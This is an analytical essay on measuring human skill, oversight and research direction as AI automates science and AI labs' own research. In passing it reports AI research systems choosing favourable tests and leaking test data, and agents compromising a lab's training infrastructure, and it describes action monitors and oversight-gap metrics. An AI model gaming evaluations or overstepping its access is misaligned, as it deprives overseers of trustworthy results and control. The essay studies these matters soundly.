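The best evidence on experts comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

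In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they had it, and after it was withdrawn (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After losing it |
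|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI with their other patients, and that such a loss may fade once the AI is gone.

This is reassuring, though the trial was too small to be conclusive. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software hadn't helped those doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

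If the explanation is right, a withdrawal test needs to measure performance at least twice. It should be measured on the first day without the AI, to gauge how much damage a sudden outage would do, and again some months later, to see whether the skill comes back.

### Taking the AI away

Experimenters are finding it harder to get people to work without AI, even briefly. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings in a second pilot, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment platform where they could record screens. Balepur and colleagues gave every student at least a limited chatbot, partly because they did not expect a complete ban to work.

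In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took about 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them roughly 20 per cent faster. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) reports that METR could not get a reliable estimate from its larger follow-up, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI.

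People who agree to work without AI are probably the ones who cope best, so a test with volunteers will overestimate what a field can do without it. The refusal rate is worth publishing alongside the results. Asking people how long a task would take them without AI is no substitute for the test, because the programmers in METR's study badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

A field could measure unaided time by paying a random sample of its researchers to repeat results without AI, under supervision. Some of the results should be the same in every round. If researchers took 40 hours to repeat those results in 2027 and a similar sample took 60 hours in 2031, the field's researchers would have lost skill. If the time rose only for new results, the work itself would have become harder to repeat.

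### Who could maintain the method?

A quicker indicator is the number of people who know a method well enough to keep it going. Software engineers call their version of this the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. Wheeler cites a 2016 study of 133 popular projects, which found that about two-thirds had a truck factor of two or less. So even before AI wrote any code, many widely used programs were close to having no one who could maintain them.

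Programs estimate the truck factor from a project's records of who wrote which lines. This assumes that people understand the code they wrote, which was roughly true when writing it forced them to think about it. Now an agent may write a module, and the record can look the same whether the person who accepted it reviewed it carefully, glanced at it or didn't review it.

Suppose a laboratory's analysis software has ten modules, and the records credit five to Ana and five to Ben. If Ana and Ben each wrote the modules credited to them, losing either person would leave half the software without an expert. If an agent wrote all ten and they only clicked "accept", the records would be identical, but the laboratory would have no expert on any module even before anyone left.

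Wheeler argues that AI has made all measures of this kind meaningless and that no adjustment can fix them. Even if they gave less weight to code an agent wrote, or to changes accepted too quickly for anyone to have read them, the record would still not show whether the person understands the code. He would instead ask people to predict what the software does with new inputs, find where a given change belongs, and explain why the designers made their choices.

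He is right that the records can't establish whether a particular person understands a module, but "meaningless" goes too far. Understanding could still be more common among people with a long record than among people without one. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, programmers knew code much better if they had prompted a chatbot to write it than if they had never seen it. This benefit of involvement may be smaller when an agent does the whole task.

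Wheeler predicts that some projects will look safe by their authorship records even though their developers do badly on tests of comprehension, and that these projects will have trouble fixing failures that no one would expect from the records. Testing this prediction could settle the matter, but nobody has done so yet.

A list of twelve authors on a scientific paper used to suggest that several people could repeat at least part of the work. If an AI system did the analysis, perhaps none of them could.

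### When an AI does the replication

The share of results that someone has independently replicated seems like an obvious sign of a healthy field, and AI could raise it quickly. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI replicate results, since confirming a result doesn't by itself produce new understanding.

Such replications can justify much more confidence in the results. Suppose half of a field's new findings are true, and a replication confirms 90 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. A finding that passes is about 95 per cent likely to be true. The benefit shrinks if the AI that repeats a study tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that ran the original. If it confirms 50 per cent of the false findings instead of 5, a finding that passes is only about 64 per cent likely to be true.

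Shared mistakes are a realistic worry. Mo describes an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two AI systems that do machine-learning research. The systems sometimes chose favourable tests or let test data leak into their training data, and re-running the same code would reproduce the leak. Readers could easily miss both failures in the finished paper, and the evaluators needed the code and the full logs to detect them.

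None of this measures what people can do without AI. The 95 per cent figure would be the same even if no scientist could have repeated the study by hand. AI replication might even reduce human capability, because researchers have traditionally learned methods by repeating published work, a form of training that Heidari and Mohseni still recommend.

Fields should therefore publish one figure for all repeated results and another for results that people have repeated without AI. People will repeat few results without AI, but the field can choose those results at random. Doctoral students could repeat 50 a year as part of their training, which would give the field an estimate of its capability without AI and give the students some practice.

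### Dependence on one closed model

A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through its owner's service, or not at all. Mo notes that companies can change such a model without telling anyone, and that the same request may produce different outputs on different days. A scientist who wants to re-run a two-year-old analysis may find that the model used for it no longer exists. Mo proposes that papers record the exact version, settings and date of access, and that companies keep old versions available or archive them.

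One possible indicator of this risk is the share of a field's results that rest on a single closed model. Suppose 45 of 100 recent results do. If the owner withdraws the model, researchers can no longer re-run any of those 45. If five unrelated models each support nine results, the total dependence is the same, but no single company's decision affects more than nine.

A measure of dependence on AI should count only results for which a model did an essential step that neither people nor another available system could redo with a reasonable amount of time and money. Counting every paper that mentions a model would exaggerate the danger. A physicist who used a chatbot to polish her English doesn't depend on it, and researchers can still check a Lean proof after the model that found it is gone.

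The open alternatives to AlphaFold 3 made biologists less dependent on one company, but did not necessarily increase the number who could work without any such program.

### Will output outgrow checking?

Mo argues that the gap between what science produces and what people can verify could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. Mo assumes that people's capacity to check stays constant, and extrapolates from METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every seven months, and more recently every four. Five years contain between eight and nine doublings at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one. Eight doublings give a factor of 256, and 15 give 32,768.

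Task length, which METR measures by how long the task would take a skilled person, is a poor proxy for the amount of output. An agent that can do a two-day task instead of a one-day one might produce one larger result instead of one smaller one, and the larger result wouldn't necessarily take twice as long to check. The number of results also depends on how many agents people run and what they ask for.

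Mo's other assumption can be relaxed within the same calculation. If output doubles every *d* months and checking capacity every *c* months, then after five years the gap has grown by a factor of

2^(60/*d* − 60/*c*).

| Checking capacity | Output doubles every 7 months | Output doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 380 | 32,768 |
| Doubles every two years | 67 | 5,800 |
| Doubles every year | 12 | 1,024 |
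| Doubles every seven months | 1 (no growth) | 86 |

The projection therefore depends heavily on an assumption that is already false in some fields. No number of referees could have checked the Riemann proof as quickly as Lean's checkers did. Sampling also helps, because the number of comprehension audits needed to detect a widespread problem doesn't rise with output.

Data from software offer a rough comparison. In the open-source projects described earlier, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by a factor of two to three from early 2024 to June 2026. If code had grown at Mo's slower doubling time while reviewers wrote the same number of comments, the ratio would have fallen about 16-fold. The actual fall was much smaller, although comments are an imperfect measure of checking and these were projects where people still reviewed most changes.

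DeepMind's collection of predicted protein structures grew about 550-fold in a year, while experimental work continued at its usual pace. Biologists can still use the predictions because tests on a sample show roughly how often they are wrong. A large gap between AI output and experimental work is more dangerous when each result needs its own check, as with a claim that a new drug is safe.

Mo's own proposals would make the projection less likely to come true. Automated checks would cover everything, and people would inspect random samples and anything suspicious, fully reviewing only the highest-stakes claims. Automated checking can expand almost without limit, but full reviews need people who could have done the work themselves, and training them still takes years.

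## Who decides what is studied?

If an AI system suggests what to study and researchers nearly always accept, they may still be able to understand and repeat every result their field publishes while having little say in which questions it asks. Human direction is also harder to test than human understanding, because no exam can establish who made a decision. An observer has to rely on records, which usually name a person even when an AI system made the choice.

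### Five steps an observer could record

Suppose a university group wants to develop a new antibiotic. Someone proposes bacterial proteins that a drug might attack, someone picks one, and someone has the power to reject that choice. After the tests, someone decides what the results mean, and someone has to answer for the project when a funder or journal asks about it. The group can give any of these roles to an AI without giving it the others.

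| Step | What an observer could record | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a question | Whether a person or an AI wrote it down first | The person may be repeating an earlier AI suggestion |
| Selecting it | Which options the person saw, and in what order | An AI may already have discarded the rest |
| Rejecting it | How often people turn down AI proposals | Few refusals could mean good proposals or inattentive people |
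| Interpreting the result | Whether the person wrote down a reading before seeing the AI's | Outside supervised settings, nobody can observe the order |
| Answering for it | Whether the named person can defend the choice without AI | She may have worked out the defence afterwards |

Scales of AI autonomy tend to combine several of these steps. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels. At level 1, AI performs single tasks, such as making a prediction, within research that people lead. At level 2, it carries out whole stages of the work, but people supply the hypothesis. At level 3, it forms, tests and revises hypotheses by itself, while a person sets broad directions and evaluates the discoveries. At level 4, which does not exist yet, it would invent new instruments, methods and concepts.

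Moving from level 2 to level 3 lets the AI choose what to test next, in addition to making proposals. It chooses as it revises its hypotheses, usually without asking anyone. The person still sets "broad directions", but these could be anything from a detailed research programme to a single sentence about resistant infections, so two groups at level 3 could differ greatly in how much they direct the research.

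### What a signature proves

Heidari and Mohseni point out that nobody can see whether the person who signed a form chose the hypothesis or just accepted the one an AI ranked first. The AI may also have made the more important choice earlier. If it generates 1,000 candidate proteins and shows the group ten, it has rejected 990 that no person considered, however carefully the group then reviews the ten.

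This is why Heidari and Mohseni want the responsible researcher to be able to state her reasons. They also want people to override AI proposals openly, so that others can contest those decisions too. Stated reasons are stronger evidence than a signature, but an AI can write those, so somebody would have to question the researcher about them, much as auditors question a team in a comprehension audit.

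The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people turn down, is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. If a group accepts 95 of 100 recommendations, the AI may be excellent, or the group may have stopped reading them. Two simple experiments could help distinguish between these two explanations.

In the first, the software shows five equally good candidates in random order. If people judge them on their merits, they should pick the one at the top about 20 per cent of the time. If they pick it 60 per cent of the time, they are often choosing it because of its position on the screen.

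In the second, researchers make a random half of their decisions before they see the AI's ranking. Suppose they pick the AI's favourite 40 per cent of the time without the ranking and 90 per cent of the time with it. The ranking has then changed at least half of their choices. People should change their minds when they get good advice, so this isn't necessarily a loss of direction, but it would be if they couldn't say what had persuaded them.

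A laboratory could also put a few seriously flawed proposals at the top of the list and see whether anyone rejects them. A rejection is only useful if the project then stops, so the laboratory should record whether it did. It should also record what happened to the person who rejected the proposal, because a researcher who would miss her targets by turning down the AI's plan has only formal authority to do so.

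### Would a perfect AI know what we want?

These tests assume that people should choose what is studied. Heidari and Mohseni follow Philip Kitcher in holding that deliberation among the people affected by research settles which questions are significant. But if an AI understood human values perfectly, it could apparently choose the right questions without that deliberation. This objection is serious because the public has little say in most research agendas today. An AI that combined the preferences of millions of people might serve them better than scientists and funders do.

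Heidari and Mohseni accept that such an AI could exist, and would welcome its help in proposing research agendas. But they argue that people's values are not fixed facts to be discovered. A group of patients might start out wanting research on survival and decide, after talking to one another, that they care more about pain. Even a correct forecast of that decision would bypass the deliberation that gives it authority. They acknowledge that deliberation is slow and expensive, and that narrow interests can capture it. They would reserve full deliberation for major decisions, as legislatures do, and let AI make many routine choices by standards that people set.

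Kitcher's ideal supports this reply less than one might expect. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he calls science well ordered if its agenda matches what well-informed representatives would choose after ideal deliberation, but he doesn't require that the deliberation take place. An agenda set by an AI that perfectly predicted the outcome could therefore meet this standard in principle. The case for letting people decide then depends mainly on whether a decision has authority only if they actually take part in it. Letting people decide also provides an independent check on AI, but, as with understanding, this matters less if people can verify that the AI is reliable.

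The objection also affects what to measure. If patients had no say in a funder's decisions ten years ago, AI cannot have taken it away. An indicator of direction should therefore record scientists' say separately from that of the affected public. AI could reduce scientists' say while increasing the public's, for example if a funder used it to collect and summarise what thousands of patients want.

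### The oversight gap

AI companies are the best-measured case, because they have started to record how much of their own research AI does. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for tracking this. They say that people have oversight of a research process to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it. The oversight gap is then

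oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

Chan and colleagues distinguish both terms from the capacity for oversight. A company may have skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools but not use them, because reviewing takes time and money.

AI can narrow the gap between the number of decisions that need a person's attention and the number that get it by freeing researchers from routine work, leaving detailed logs and eventually making fewer errors than people do. It can also widen the gap by producing more work to review and leaving fewer people who know the systems well. Suppose 500 decisions a week need a person's attention and 400 get it, and a year later 2,000 need it and 900 get it. People are overseeing more than twice as many decisions, but the gap has grown from 100 to 1,100.

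No real figures of this kind exist, partly because people disagree about how much oversight a decision needs. Chan and colleagues therefore look for signs that the need for oversight is rising or falling instead of trying to quantify it. Three of their metrics are especially relevant to who directs research.

| Metric | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI supplied the options, analysed the evidence, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged | Researchers may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations |
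| Researchers' time | How much of the day goes on doing research, directing AI and reviewing its output | Software cannot see how hard someone is thinking |
| AI permissions | Which actions AI may take, and what human approval each one needs | Approval may be a formality |

The first metric is the most useful here because it distinguishes an AI that proposes options from one that in effect chooses among them. High-stakes decisions include launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams and releasing a model. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the survey to the existing approval process for these decisions. They list this metric among the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight, but elsewhere rate its feasibility as only low to moderate because each company must first define which decisions count as high-stakes. The answers would reveal a company's strategy, so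 the researchers recommend that governments collect them confidentially.

The metrics are more informative together. For example, a company's rules may require human approval before an AI starts a large training run, but if time records show that the approver spent 90 seconds on the decision, the rule achieves little.

Chan and colleagues also warn that AI could take over most research tasks while progress still depended on one human activity, such as providing high-level direction. Automating that last activity might speed up research dramatically but barely change the metrics. For example, if 98 of 100 tasks are already automated and the other two involve setting direction, automating those two raises the automated share only from 98 to 100 per cent. Human direction therefore needs a separate measure, because an average that includes tasks such as coding would hide its loss.

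### What it means that Claude "leads"

The research group Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty tasks involved in AI research in June 2026, with a scale for rating how far AI has automated each one. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) defines the levels as follows:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1: Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | The same work as before |
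| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies this scale to the company's own work, as one of three measurements it introduces. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. The share that Claude led had been below 1 per cent in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*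 (2026).

A small improvement can move a task from level 3 to level 4, so such a fast rise does not mean that a quarter of the work changed completely in six months. The headline figure could soon jump again, because at least 64 per cent of the work was still at level 3 in August.

Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks found in internal records, messages and documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how each kind of work was done, and a separate Claude grader assigned levels to Claude's role. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as "quite subjective", and having Claude rate its own role could bias Anthropic's ratings in either direction. Anthropic could estimate this bias by having outside researchers rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

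Even a perfectly accurate rating would not measure understanding. At level 4 a person approves the output, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that the definition does not require her to understand it. A team that can explain every choice Claude made would get the same rating as a team that approves whatever passes the tests. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when things break and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

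The scale also measures direction incompletely, because it does not record who made the high-level request. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, published a guide in July 2026 that divides the adoption of AI into steps. He placed Anthropic on the third step and moving towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". A task could be at level 4 on the scale whether a person or another copy of Claude requested it.

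Bodkin and colleagues conclude that a person's approval of AI output is meaningless if she doesn't understand it. This is too strong for some decisions. A funder who cannot follow the chemistry can still refuse to pay for research on nerve agents, and her refusal matters. The conclusion is more convincing for decisions about methods and findings, where a person can hardly have good reasons to refuse unless she sees what is wrong.

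Anthropic's second measurement is how well it oversees its agents. One system checks actions before agents carry them out. IT之家 reports that this system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or over 21,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. If the automatic ranking works well, 50 may be enough to catch the most dangerous behaviour. But these figures are about safety, and an agent could pass every check while working on something no person chose.

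The third measurement, how the company divides its computing power, reflects its priorities more directly. But safety research's share understates the effort put into it because, as Anthropic notes, this research usually needs less computing power than training new models.

### Interventions and refusals

OpenAI published comparable figures in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company states that "People still set our research priorities", and that people also judge which ideas to pursue and whether to pause or release a system. As evidence, it reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write, and that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

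The planning figure is weak evidence because OpenAI measured it in tokens, the pieces of words that models produce. A 500-token recommendation can lead to 5 million tokens of coding. Planning would then make up 0.01 per cent of the output even if AI had made every important choice.

The intervention rate is better evidence that people are involved, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not distinguish someone who understands the code from someone who keeps asking for changes until the output looks right. It would be more useful if it counted changes to the goal, changes to the method and error fixes separately. They also point out that neither company has said at what value of any metric it would limit automation.

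By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, but researchers used them very unevenly. The median researcher used just over $600 of AI computation a day, while the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) likewise describes a few users who are comfortable running many agents and a majority who use them sparingly. If this continues, a small group could end up directing most of the research, even though every agent answers to a person. Chan and colleagues raise a related concern that a company with far fewer researchers would have fewer people able to object to a dangerous decision.

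The best evidence of human direction in OpenAI's report is that people used their authority to stop some training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, though some training continued, mostly to test new safeguards.

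The consequences of a refusal need recording too, as a further restriction in August shows. It applied to Astra, a class of highly capable models, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used to train Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved computing power to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. The restriction therefore changed what the company worked on but had little effect on how much training it did.

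METR, an outside organisation, checked some of this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

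This independently supports the claim that people still lead the research, but readers have to take much of it on trust. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. Chan and colleagues recommend outside checks partly because a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention.

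### Who chose the problems in mathematics?

For its October release of mathematical results, OpenAI selected about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had proposed in the existing literature. Its model attempted them, and the company reported results on 372, or about 9 per cent. Mathematicians now have to work out what the results mean. The fact that mathematicians wrote the questions is some evidence that humans direct the research, but limited evidence, because a company decided which questions to answer first.

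OpenAI also decided which problems deserved extra effort. Leech and colleagues report that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing. OpenAI says its result on the zeros of the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that this result used far more computing. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance people gave the model on the rest.

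AI helped define which results were important. Leech and colleagues note that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems produced that ranking. If mathematicians, funders and companies all start to consult such a list, it could influence what people study without anyone having agreed that it should.

People outside a field have always influenced which questions it studies, and a mathematician can still ignore OpenAI's choices. But someone who has spent years on one of the 372 problems must now change her plans, whether or not she wanted that problem solved first. Others will spend time checking and explaining the results instead of working on their own questions.

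Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), who organised a September 2025 workshop in Leiden, had warned of something similar in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*. They write that "means reshape ends", and fear that the capabilities of new technology will dictate what counts as significant in mathematics and that commercial interest will pull the field the same way. They want mathematicians' own values to guide how the field adopts AI, although they found that workshop participants disagreed about what those values are.

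Commelin and colleagues propose that mathematicians signal what they care about by creating their own benchmarks, the standard tests that AI developers try to do well on. They also want the field to build open tools so that it depends less on any single company. Some participants began drafting a statement of ethical principles at the workshop. According to Heidari and Mohseni, the Leiden Declaration bases its norms for AI in mathematics on the value of understanding.

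Such statements can guide mathematicians but do not bind companies, as Heidari and Mohseni concede about their own recommendations. The October release only partly meets their standard. They approve of publishing results openly with machine-checkable proofs, but not of publishing them faster than the community can examine them.

A mathematical society could measure whether companies follow the field's priorities by publishing, in advance, the 200 open problems its members most want solved. If a company then attempted 20 of these and 20 of another 200 problems of similar difficulty, the members' priorities would appear to have had no effect on its choices. The society would need a list of the problems the company attempted, because which ones it solved also depends on its model's abilities.

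### Can AI judge what is worth doing?

If AI systems were bad at judging research, people would have a practical reason to keep making the decisions themselves. But Chan and colleagues noted in March 2026 that most benchmarks mainly tested software engineering, rather than how well AI generates research ideas and decides which to pursue first.

In an early experiment from 2025, Wen and others had AI systems predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. In some cases the systems outperformed human experts. Making such predictions is part of research judgment, since a laboratory cannot test every idea. But somebody had already decided what to improve, and benchmark results determined which predictions were correct.

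An AI model's ability to choose between two goals is harder to test, because no experiment can settle which goal is better. Researchers could compare the model's choices with those of experts, but experts disagree, so a model that differed from them might sometimes be right. The test would also need many pairs of proposals. If a model agreed with the experts on 60 of 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the result would be barely distinguishable from guessing.

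Another approach is to record how far AI has taken over such judgments in practice. People seem to disagree about tasks that need some "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, so Epoch AI tried to divide these more finely than other tasks in its scale. Companies that use the scale could therefore report them separately.

An AI that predicts benchmark results very well might still find the best way to improve something that nobody should be trying to improve. Perfect agreement with experts would show only that a model can predict their preferences. In Heidari and Mohseni's view, people would still have to decide whether those preferences should guide research.

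### Declaring who did what

Journals could collect evidence about who directs research each time they publish a paper. Many already ask authors to state their contributions using CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which separates roles such as conceptualization (forming the question), methodology, investigation and writing. But CRediT was designed to credit people, so an author who accepted a question proposed by an AI can claim conceptualization without mentioning the AI.

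Newer schemes record how people and AI divide the work of research. GAIDeT, a taxonomy introduced in 2025, lets authors declare which tasks they delegated to generative AI at each stage of their research. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as lead authors, asked for a rating of how much people and AI each contributed to the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing. Thousands of such declarations could show which steps researchers hand over first, and whether forming the question is one of them.

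Declarations are still self-reports, and authors have reasons to adjust them. They may play down the AI's role when submitting to a traditional journal, or exaggerate it when submitting to a conference for AI authors. Heidari and Mohseni argue that others can catch a false claim to understand a result by questioning the authors, but cannot check an account of how the work was done. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore judge authors mainly by whether those authors can answer for each decision. Peer reviewers would also have to answer for their recommendations.

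A declaration would be more useful if it included a decision that readers could question. Beside the entry for conceptualization, authors could list the main options an AI proposed and explain which one they chose and why they rejected the others. The antibiotic group might write that the AI ranked ten proteins and that they chose the third because the first two closely resemble human proteins, so a drug that attacked them could be toxic. Other biologists could then judge that reason and ask the group about it.

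## What can publication records show?

Declarations of who did what are new, but other records go back decades. Databases hold the authors, dates, wording and reference lists of tens of millions of papers. Scientometrics is the quantitative study of science through such records. Unlike comprehension audits, it can cover whole disciplines without examining individual scientists, and it can compare this year with 1980.

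Publication records show what scientists did, but we can only infer what they understood. A biologist who cites a paper on heart disease may have worked through its statistics, read only the abstract, copied the reference from a colleague's paper or accepted a chatbot's suggestion. The citation looks the same in every case. Records of topics are ambiguous too. If thousands of scientists move to one subject, they may have judged it important, or their tools may have made it easy to study.

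### Do papers that use AI cover fewer topics?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where many people develop AI rather than apply it.

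They first had to find the papers that used AI. They trained BERT, an early language model, to distinguish papers in AI journals and conferences from a random sample of other papers by their titles and abstracts. Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts per paper, and agreed almost perfectly. Measured against their labels, the model had an F1-score of 0.875 out of 1, which combines the share of AI papers it found with the share of papers it flagged that did use AI. One of its mistakes was a geoscience paper about "deep" uncertainty.

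The program flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Most used AI to analyse data, for example to recognise patterns in images, so the study provides little evidence about scientists who write with chatbots. A scientist who used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract counts as a non-user.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers. These act as coordinates, so papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers drew 1,000 papers from a discipline, found their average position **c**, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

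knowledge extent = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖,

where **p**ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They repeated this 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for the rest. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

A single unusual paper can greatly change the farthest distance. But the AI papers were also more tightly clustered when measured by entropy, which takes the whole distribution into account, so they probably do cover a narrower range.

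It is less clear that AI caused this. Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but they compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, not science before and after AI. Papers that share any method will tend to look alike, because they share its vocabulary and address the kinds of problem it suits. Papers that use electron microscopes might also cover a narrower range of topics than all other papers combined. Comparing AI with several other methods would show whether it is unusual.

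The finding bears on human direction because a narrower range of topics could mean that the tools available are influencing what scientists choose to study. Hao and colleagues found that AI use in a topic was almost unrelated to the topic's earlier citations and funding but was correlated with the availability of data. The correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. They measured availability by how often papers on the topic use words such as "data" and "dataset", which AI papers use a lot, so part of the correlation may be circular. AI can also widen research by supplying missing data, as AlphaFold did for proteins without known structures.

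### Do scientists who cite the same AI paper read one another?

Hao and colleagues also measured what they call follow-on engagement, how often the papers that cite a given paper also cite each other. If *n* papers cite it, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among them. If *k* of those pairs are linked by a citation, then

follow-on engagement = 2*k* / *n*(*n* − 1).

If ten papers cite the same paper, they form 45 pairs, and nine links between them would give an engagement of 20 per cent. Engagement around AI papers was 22 per cent lower, which here would mean about seven links instead of nine. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many scientists follow the same famous paper without taking notice of each other.

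If scientists responded less to one another's work, critical assessment would suffer. But the engagement ratio also falls when a paper simply gets more citations. Suppose each citing paper cites two of the others. Engagement is then 40 per cent with 11 citing papers and 4 per cent with 101, although each paper still cites two others. AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, and the formula does not correct for this. The work that cites an AI paper also covers a slightly wider range of subjects, by 3.46 per cent, which could lower the ratio too, because a cardiologist and a geologist who use the same technique have little reason to read each other's work.

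The study also found a pattern that suggests wasted effort through duplication. Among papers that cite the same work, the most similar pairs in which neither paper cites the other are much more alike than the most similar pairs in which one does. However, the sample contained about ten times as many pairs without a citation between them as pairs with one, and the most similar pair in a larger group will usually be more similar by chance.

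### What do scientists gain by using AI?

Individual scientists appear to gain a lot from using AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Among scientists who began as junior team members, AI users led their first project 1.37 years sooner than non-users.

But this study counts anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user, and prolific scientists have more chances to write one. If each paper had a 1 per cent chance of involving AI, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 63 per cent chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with two papers would have a 2 per cent chance. AI users would then be more productive on average even if AI had no effect on productivity.

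Hao and colleagues reduced this problem by matching scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the users were receiving 24 per cent more citations and publishing 10 per cent more papers a year. These are much smaller gains, and ambition or a well-equipped laboratory could still explain some of them, but they are large enough to influence which questions a young scientist picks.

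AI papers had 31 per cent fewer junior authors on average than other papers (1.99 instead of 2.89), but only 11 per cent fewer established ones. If AI is replacing the work that beginners learn from, the field may later lack people who can do that work without AI. A simpler possible explanation is that AI papers are mostly computational and never needed many people in the laboratory. Comparing them with other computational papers would help to show which explanation is right.

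### Has science as a whole become narrower?

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million full-text papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025, looking for a change in trends after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

Bekkerman and colleagues measured the diversity of topics by picking pairs of papers at random and calculating how little their vocabulary overlaps, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The average barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell steadily, but the fall began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. They attribute the fall to the field's concentration on deep learning.

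In the health and life sciences, diversity appeared to drop faster after 2022. The researchers read through the most common terms and found that many came from standard passages about licences, data sharing and authors' roles, which journals had been adding to papers. Most of the drop disappeared after they removed 105 of these phrases. Without this check, a drop that came after chatbots became popular could have been mistaken for evidence that AI was narrowing medical research.

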